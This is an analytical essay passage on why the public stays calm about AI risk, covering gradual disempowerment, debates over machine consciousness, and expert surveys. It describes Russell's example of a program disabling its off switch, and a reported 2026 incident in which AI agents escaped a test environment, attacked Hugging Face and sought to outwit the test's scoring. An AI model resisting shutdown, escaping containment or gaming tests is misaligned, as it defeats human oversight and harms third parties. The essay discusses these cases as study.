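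In a hypothetical country, the government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI does more of the work, this share falls by two percentage points a year. No budget looks very different from the one before, but after 25 years the share is 10%. The government once needed healthy, educated workers to pay its bills, and now it can pay them without most of its citizens. Elections may still take place, but voters have lost their leverage, and nobody can name the year in which that happened.

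*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, disputes the economics. People who no longer earn wages can still own companies. If all the income from AI goes to human owners, humans as a group have lost nothing, although a few of them may end up with nearly everything. The government in the example could also tax the AI companies' profits. Political leaders with honest AI advisers could see that they were about to lose power and agree among themselves to prevent it. The notes therefore treat the disempowerment of everyone as much less likely than either a small group of people taking control or AI systems pursuing goals that their owners do not share.

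The notes also present gradual change as a reason for calm. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a slow loss of influence would give people years to study the problem, probably with help from AI. But the observer who waited for a 10% monthly rise also had years. Extra time helps only people who compare the present with a distant enough past. It would not help much in the world the notes themselves describe, where most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger and to see warnings as an attack on their status.

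In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios treat the public as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss of influence leads to another but neglect the resistance that might slow the process. They assume that security forces with AI would prevent a revolution. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks the professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organize than those workers were.

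He adds that a movement's ideas can spread quickly even when its grievances grow slowly. People may also react to what they expect machines to do later. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of social upheaval, which begins before superintelligence exists. If he is right, the public response could be sudden even if progress is gradual.

The machine-breakers only partly support this. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. They were also defending their livelihoods. A worker notices losing a job, however slowly the machines improved beforehand, but a voter has no comparable event to notice when her government gradually stops needing her.

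### How gradual progress has been

These arguments mostly rely on the assumption that machines improve in small steps, and whether they do depends on the measure. Progress has been fast but fairly steady on the Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, or slightly more than one point a month. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier.

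Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a machine has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, have risen sharply rather than gradually. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score was 0.50% in March 2026. It was about 30% in late July and 62.7% in early September.

Both records could describe the same progress. Suppose that a machine's odds of success, meaning its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing, triple every month. The pace never changes, but the score does this:

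| Months since the start | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 79% |

An observer who reacts to a rise of more than ten percentage points in a month sees nothing remarkable until the fourth month, when she sees what looks like a breakthrough. Later the score approaches 100%, and the test can no longer show any improvement. The real scores from July and September are close to this curve, although three scores from different companies' models are not enough evidence that the odds tripled every month.

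People can also dispute the size of the jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with software features that OpenAI, its maker, had designed. The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies, but someone who wants to know what the model can do with the best available tools might reasonably prefer the higher one. Yudkowsky expected every sign of progress to provoke this kind of argument.

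Most people follow neither measure and learn about AI from products. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees many small improvements, while someone who tried one in 2023 and returns in 2026 sees three years of progress together. People can also see the results of years of research at once in a single product, as they did with ChatGPT. Researchers have tested whether the way a slow trend is displayed changes how people perceive it.

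If gradual change keeps people calm, those who return to AI after a long gap should be more alarmed than daily users. But we would expect the same difference if AI's usefulness keeps people calm, because daily users probably benefit more. A pollster would have to compare people who benefit equally from AI but have seen its progress at different intervals to separate the two explanations.

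## The argument that experts disagree about conscious machines

Usefulness and gradual improvement could keep people calm about almost any technology. The third standard reason for calm applies only to machines that might have minds:

1. A machine could threaten people of its own accord only if it were self-conscious.
2. Experts disagree about whether a self-conscious machine is possible.
3. A danger is not urgent while experts disagree about whether it is possible.
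4. Limits on machine intelligence are therefore not urgent.

Few people spell the argument out. More often, someone remarks that a computer doesn't really want anything, or that scientists can't even agree on what consciousness is. Scientists do disagree, and their dispute is about as old as the electronic computer.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester University, gave a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons. He said a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be "warmed by flattery", though one could easily be made to signal such feelings artificially. Jefferson was still attacking the idea of a thinking machine in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines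 Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with the mathematician Alan Turing and two other academics.

Turing (1950) had already answered Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed an imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If Jefferson was right, a machine could win the game without thinking.

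Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and likewise the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, which people avoid by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing added that oral examiners already use something like his game to find out whether a student understands a subject or has only memorized it. He imagined one questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine's answers "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering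 like this.

Turing's comparison with other people is weaker than he makes it sound. I know that my neighbor has a brain like mine and talks like me, so I can doubt that a machine is conscious without doubting that she is. Turing shows that we usually judge minds by behavior, but not that behavior is enough when everything else is different. He admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone needed to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could win his game. The same may be true of deciding whether a machine is dangerous.

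Turing also discussed the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better believe they are impossible. He thought people seldom said this openly, but that it affected most of those who considered the question. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most. If he was right, some people doubt that machines can think because the idea alarms them, and the disagreement explanation reverses cause and effect for those people.

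### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds.

His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the right answer is no, although this is not in the story. The program could answer questions like this because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said it understood the story.

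Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined that he was locked in a room:

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Without telling him, they call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the rules a program.
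5. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. If the people outside also ask him questions in English, his answers are no better than the Chinese ones, but he knows what "hamburger" means. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

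Searle heard the reply at Berkeley that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objected to the idea that a separate part of the man's mind would now understand it. He argued that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are correct, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough to show understanding.

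That is a fair objection, but Searle has a similar problem. He is sure that nothing in the man understands Chinese because the man says he doesn't understand it, but if a separate part of him did understand it, he might not know.

Searle regarded brains as machines that think, and he accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. He also assumed in his thought experiment that the room's answers were perfect, which matters more to the question of danger. If the people outside asked in Chinese how to break into a bank's network, and the program was good enough, the instructions they got back would work whether or not anyone in the room understood them.

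### Searle's reassurance

Searle nevertheless concluded in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves "is not a real danger", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He agreed that consciousness doesn't matter if we only want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought that a machine without consciousness could not have a real malicious motive, and that people therefore had no reason to fear one.

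The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) begins its account of the review with "John Searle wants to reassure us." This is a clear example of the first premise but does not involve the other two, since Searle was confident that computers have no motives and did not need to appeal to disagreement among experts.

Searle's argument depends on the word "malicious". The machine in Bostrom's story turns the earth into paperclip factories without any malice toward people. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle with drawing out important ambiguities in our concepts of mind, but complains that he barely engages with Bostrom's ideas. MIRI exists largely because its founders believe in the danger, so it was not neutral, but its complaint seems right. Searle was asking whether a computer can really want something, which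 is a different question from Bostrom's about what it would do.

### The exchange in *Futures*

The same confusion appears in an earlier debate. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, argued that human-level machine intelligence might well arrive within fifty years. He expected computers to match the brain's processing power long before 2050, and thought researchers could develop the software by learning how the brain works. The journal *Futures* published the article in 2003 with five commentaries.

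Ellen Jenkins, commenting on Bostrom's article, thought he had confused progress towards AI's modest, immediate goals with progress towards "autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings". She noted that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous and conscious AI was possible. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that these doubts were consistent with a substantial probability that it was possible, especially since many other AI researchers believed it was. He also pointed out that his article had said nothing about whether the machines would be conscious.

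Bostrom was right that when experts disagree about whether something is possible, an outsider has no grounds for treating it as impossible. However, neither he nor Jenkins said how many researchers were on each side. This matters because Jenkins would have had a much better point if 95% of experts had been doubtful.

Bostrom's remark about consciousness answers only half of Jenkins's objection. She also mentioned autonomy, which Bostrom did assume in his article. He describes the machines as "potentially independent agents" that could make their own plans and might be better viewed as persons. A researcher would therefore disagree with him by doubting that a machine could ever act independently, but not by doubting only that it could feel anything.

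Jenkins agreed that the scenario deserved serious attention, so she was not simply using disagreement to dismiss the subject. But she resisted alarm, writing that before people feel threatened, "we should make sure we actually are threatened". This is sensible advice if people can find out in time.

Another commentator, Rakesh Kapoor, described AI as "value-less and soul-less" and thought human-level machines were undesirable, partly because they lacked an inner life. The belief that machines have no feelings can therefore worry some people as well as reassure others.

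### Danger without experience

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the danger to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argued that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly, so a sufficiently capable machine will do damage in pursuit of an incorrect one, whether or not it feels anything.

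A program can disable its off switch without fearing death. Suppose it scores 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 10% chance that the operator will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90 points. If disabling the switch loses two points, its expected score is 98. A program that chooses the option with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch. It would switch itself off just as readily if that scored more.

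The designers could subtract 20 points for disabling the switch, and this program would then leave it alone. But they would also have to penalize the program for copying itself to another computer, misleading the operator, and doing anything else that had the same effect. Russell thinks they would miss something. He points out that Turing had considered turning off the power "at strategic moments" and had little faith in it.

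This example works only if the program has information about the switch, can predict what the operator will do, and can act on the prediction. A chess program with no information about its plug is harmless however well it plays. Also, not every AI system chooses actions by maximizing a fixed score. Russell's argument therefore requires broad ability and a badly chosen goal instead of consciousness, and someone can reasonably doubt that future machines will meet those conditions.

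Two well-known skeptics have challenged the part about goals. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that AIs would have no self-preservation instincts or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker said that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell answered that a machine with almost any goal would avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve much if it is off. This seems to me a good answer about self-preservation, but not about jealousy, which is useless for most goals.

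The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected instead that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell agreed that the program might understand them perfectly well, but said it wouldn't treat them as problems unless its objective required it to. He compared it to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

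Tamlyn Hunt, who researches consciousness, made the point more simply in Scientific American's *Here’s Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*. Hunt thought the chatbots of 2023 were probably not conscious, but wrote that a nuclear bomb can kill millions "without any consciousness whatsoever". That does not quite answer Searle, because a person has to launch a bomb and Searle was talking about machines that attack people by themselves.

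An event in July 2026 is better evidence. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it. People had given the agents a hacking task but had not asked for this attack. Observers could establish what happened without deciding whether the agents were conscious.

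The first premise is therefore false as a general rule. Consciousness might still make a machine more dangerous, for example if it could suffer and came to resent its owners. Consciousness also matters a great deal for how people should treat machines, which is a separate question from whether machines can hurt people.

### What disagreement implies about risk

Suppose the first premise were true after all. The argument would still need the third, that a disputed danger is not urgent.

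If half of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0% and the other half put it at 10%, the average is 5%. Most people would not board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, even if half the engineers said it was perfectly safe.

The same is true if the dispute is only about consciousness. Suppose only a conscious superintelligence would be dangerous, and it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build one should put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. To put it at 0.1%, she would have to be 99% sure that nobody ever will. So calm is reasonable only if experts nearly agree that conscious machines will never exist, and a dispute about them is evidence that they don't agree.

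A skeptic can object that an expert who answers 0% because of a strong argument should count for more in the average than one who answers 10% because it sounds cautious. The skeptic can also object that if nobody has a good basis for a number, averaging the numbers doesn't create one. These objections are fair, but they are reasons to examine the experts' arguments, and someone who is calm merely because experts disagree hasn't done that.

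How a pollster summarizes the answers also matters. If 51 of 100 experts put the chance of disaster at 0% and 49 put it at 10%, the median is 0% and the mean is 4.9%. One newspaper could report the survey as showing that the typical expert sees no risk, and another as showing that experts see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

Experts have argued about conscious machines since 1949 and still have no accepted test that would settle the matter. Waiting for them to agree would make sense if they were likely to agree soon and the delay would do little harm.

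### Skeptics who do not mention consciousness

Many AI researchers who think the danger is small have reasons that don't depend on consciousness. Andrew Ng, for example, objects that superintelligence is a remote problem, and compared worrying about it to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

Russell replied that when to start worrying depends on how long preparation takes as well as how far off the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong because companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, which he likened to planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Still, the asteroid is a known object due on a known date, and Ng could say that neither is true of a superintelligence.

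The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin gave a more detailed case in Communications of the ACM. They made four main points:

- The speed of computer chips had grown exponentially, but AI had not. It had advanced in irregular and often unexpected spurts.
- Nearly all the recent successes were in narrow tasks, such as recognizing images, for which researchers had large amounts of labeled data.
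- Copying the brain would be harder than it sounds. Scientists had essentially mapped the nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain worked.
- The case for existential risk seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility", and a great many other threats are logically possible too.

They called the probability of a runaway superintelligence "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and said that most leading researchers agreed. They contrasted AI with climate change and gene editing, which scientists understood well enough to estimate the danger and plan a response.

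Their second point is much weaker now that companies train chatbots largely on unlabeled text, and a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss sonnets. The point about logical possibility holds up better. Showing that a disaster is conceivable does not show that it is likely, and people who want expensive limits on AI should need a stronger argument than that nobody can rule it out. But Dubhashi and Lappin also said that researchers understood AI too poorly to make a credible risk assessment. If so, researchers could not be sure that the risk was "exceedingly small" either.

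Dubhashi and Lappin did worry about AI's effect on employment. They cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some western economies within a few decades, and called this a major crisis of public policy. Other critics worry that speculative dangers draw attention away from current ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labor rights among the problems these critics think society is neglecting.

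This may be true when a legislature has time to pass only one law on AI, but it is less convincing when the same rule would help with both, as a requirement to test models before release might. Even if these critics are right, they have given a reason to regulate AI for the harm it is doing now. Many of them are asking for limits, so they are poor evidence that disagreement among experts explains why so few people have asked for them.

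### How divided AI researchers are

Jenkins and Bostrom could say only that "many" researchers took each side. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed large numbers of researchers about the effects of AI. The surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence does not mention consciousness. It requires only that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people.

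The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two academic venues. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment.

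AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

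The median had been 5% a year earlier. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents answer differently, and the change may be less dramatic than it looks. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers.

Estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will have a 50% chance of existing have also moved:

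| Year of survey | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, respondents to the 2024 survey answered 2098. Yudkowsky had complained about the same gap between the two answers in the first survey.

Respondents disagreed about what to do. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

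Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Even if everyone who didn't reply sees no risk, about 760 published AI researchers would still have given a chance of 10% or more. That is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics, but it is under 4% of the people invited. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in these venues. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the surveys' reliability because they misunderstand the method.

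A reader who asks a chatbot for a second opinion probably won't get an independent one. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question and concluded that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts.

Researchers can also recognize a risk without worrying about it most. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

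*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns from 24 types of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralization of power, picked by 23.5%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5%, so the experts had some shared priorities but nothing close to a consensus.

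In the most recent survey, conducted in early October 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development.

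With 103 respondents, sampling error alone can shift a result by about ten percentage points either way, so the difference from 2024 is not good evidence of a trend. But only four respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was impossible. Researchers now disagree much more about when it will come and how dangerous it will be than about whether it can exist, and those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk did not first need to decide whether machines could be conscious.

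### What researchers and the public think about machines with experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults directly about consciousness. It defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, from which to perceive things and feel pleasure or pain. The survey's definition is close to what the disagreement argument means by self-consciousness, but it does not require a machine to be aware of itself.

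| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance that it will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance that it will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 46% | 59% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build it | 17% | 41% |
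| Agree that governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |

Most respondents in both groups thought conscious machines were more likely than not by the end of the century. The typical researcher put the chance that they will never exist at 10%, though the mean was almost 29% because a minority gave a much higher figure. Experts do disagree, but someone who hears only that might imagine a more even split.

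The survey provides some evidence that people believe the first premise. Only 14% of the public disagreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, though most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. So people who doubt that machines can be conscious may also doubt that machines can become very capable, and feel safer for that reason. They may be less reassured when a chatbot they consider unconscious does this work.

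The third premise, that uncertainty makes people feel there is no hurry, has less support. Most of the public thought it unlikely that conscious AI existed yet, but two thirds wanted regulation immediately and 85% wanted developers to start adopting safeguards now.

Comparing researchers with the public also gives evidence against the explanation. Researchers were less likely to think that conscious AI would never exist, so if the explanation were right, they should have been more supportive of regulation. They were less supportive, with 41% in favor of regulation now and 40% against. But this is not a fair test of the effect of beliefs about consciousness, because researchers differ from the public in many other ways and some of them might have to comply with the rules. Experiments in which people read different accounts of expert opinion come closer to a fair test.

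These results have other limits. The 66% support for regulation applies only to AI with subjective experience, not to all AI. Some respondents may have wanted to protect people and others to protect the machines, and the survey cannot separate these motives. Each person saw only seven of the fourteen statements about danger and policy, so roughly half of each sample answered any one of them. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, although the invitation gave the topic only as AI, which reduces the chance that strong views about consciousness affected who replied.

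Most of the respondents had probably not thought much about conscious machines before the survey. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists.

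## Warnings and press coverage from 1950 to 2022

Turing warned in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes this in a timeline of early ideas about the risk. Over the next seventy years, other prominent scientists repeated the warning and newspapers reported it, but very few of those who gave it asked for rules to limit AI.

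### Norbert Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wrote in his autobiography that he had decided to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology. In December 1959 he lectured on these dangers to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal, Science, published the lecture in May 1960.

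Wiener (1960) opened *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by attributing the public's calm to the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that its makers can therefore always control it. He disagreed, citing an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

His argument had four steps:

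1. A machine that learns can find strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. It works so fast that they may understand what it did only after it has finished.
3. To prevent a disaster, they need to know what it is doing while they can still stop it.
4. They should therefore be quite sure, before they start it, that its purpose is the one they really want.

A factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games might similarly choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

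Wiener asked scientists to use the "full strength of our imagination" to examine where the technology might lead. He also rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush ahead. He did not propose a law, an agency or a pause.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered in Science that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). On this view, a rule about machines would achieve little, since only the programmer can want anything. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

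Samuel's argument is a good answer to someone who expects machines to rebel, but the bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, and he is ruined because he gave it the wrong instructions. Samuel could reply that this is an ordinary programming mistake, which people can correct, but the dispute was about whether they would notice it in time. Half a century later, Searle and Bostrom failed to address each other's arguments in much the same way.

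Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster were fair evidence that the computers of that period were safe, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable machines that Wiener thought would bring the danger nearer.

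Newspapers covered both men. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 in which IBM experts say that electronic brains offer no threat. The article originally came from Pessimists Archive, which collects past scares about technology and so has a reason to pick the most striking clippings. The clippings show that the warning reached the press, but not how many people read or believed it.

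### How a business magazine dismissed the fear

In October 1964 Fortune published *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article on whether computers would overpower people. It described three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that most people would be humiliatingly inferior to them, and that people would let them make important decisions.

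Columnists worried about unemployment. In 1964 a group of 34 well-known intellectuals signed *The Triple Revolution*, a statement on automation and jobs, and the journal Modern Age reported that over 500 newspapers and magazines carried stories about it within a year. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a hot topic at the time for both policymakers and the media. Americans in the 1960s could therefore become alarmed about machines, and some wanted the government to act, but they mainly feared losing work.

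Burck relied on Samuel to answer the second fear. Samuel thought that to build an intelligent machine, people would have to understand intelligence better than the machine did, and would therefore stay in charge. He admitted one possible exception, a machine that was as complex as the brain and acted independently, but guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

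Burck added that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But by his own figures, the brain has 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, which comes to $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total is about $1 trillion, a millionth of his estimate.

David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had raised the third fear, warning in Science that a computer's neat answers tempt people to stop making their own judgments. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for anyone to intervene. They wanted people to be sure they knew what they were doing, but they did not ask for a law.

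Burck conceded that only fools would ignore the warnings, then gave two reasons for calm. One was that "the very fact that the warnings have been given" showed that people were unlikely to overlook them. But a warning is a reason to worry less only if somebody acts on it. Burck's evidence was that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

His other reason was that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. That is true while the machine decides badly, but once it makes better decisions than the managers, competition favors the company that hands over more decisions, as Kaczynski predicted.

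Burck also appealed to the usefulness of computers. He thought it would be foolish to use the warnings to deny their value, and that people could no more give up the computer than the steam engine. The usefulness explanation therefore has at least one clear example, although Burck was a journalist making a case and may not have thought like his readers.

### I. J. Good wanted the machine built early

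The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, expected far more from machines than Samuel did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would cause an "explosion". He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

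Good's better-known paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and they would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

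Someone who thinks a machine might exterminate humanity may still consider it dangerous to limit research, if they also think people need the machine to survive. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good believed people faced so many dangers, including war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them. Bostrom later gave a similar reason for building superintelligence.

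Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a weak safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine's own advice, which is worth having only if the machine is already on their side.

Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection of extracts from the paper, stops just before the condition. Readers who know the paper only from such quotations don't see the warning.

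Good did not call for rules, but he said that his remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent" and deserved emphasis outside science fiction. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

### Failed predictions and the AI winters

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also predicted when intelligent machines would be built, and most of the dates passed without the predicted machine. Burck reported all of the predictions below except Good's.

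| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1964 | People may be able to hold a reasonable conversation with a machine | 1974 | Chatbots could do this by about 2022 |
| Samuel, 1964 | Businessmen may discuss problems with computers almost as they do with employees | 1984 | Also about 2022 |
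| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist | 2000 | Nobody had built one |

Governments and companies cut their spending on AI in the 1970s, and again starting in 1987, because it had not done what researchers promised. Such periods are called "AI winters."

After such failures it was reasonable to distrust researchers' dates, but the failures gave no grounds for believing that such machines were centuries away. Suppose that in 1965 someone thought the forecasters were equally likely to be good, with 90% of their predictions coming true, or bad, with only 10% coming true. After one failed prediction, she should have been 90% sure that they were bad. But a bad forecaster's date is little evidence of when the machines will arrive, whether early or late.

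The AI winters probably made that belief easier to hold. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied thirty years of New York Times articles and found that complaints that AI was making too little progress were more common in the past. The newspaper's coverage of AI fell after 1987 and reached its lowest level in 1995. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Vinge published his warning about superhuman machines in 1993, while coverage was falling.

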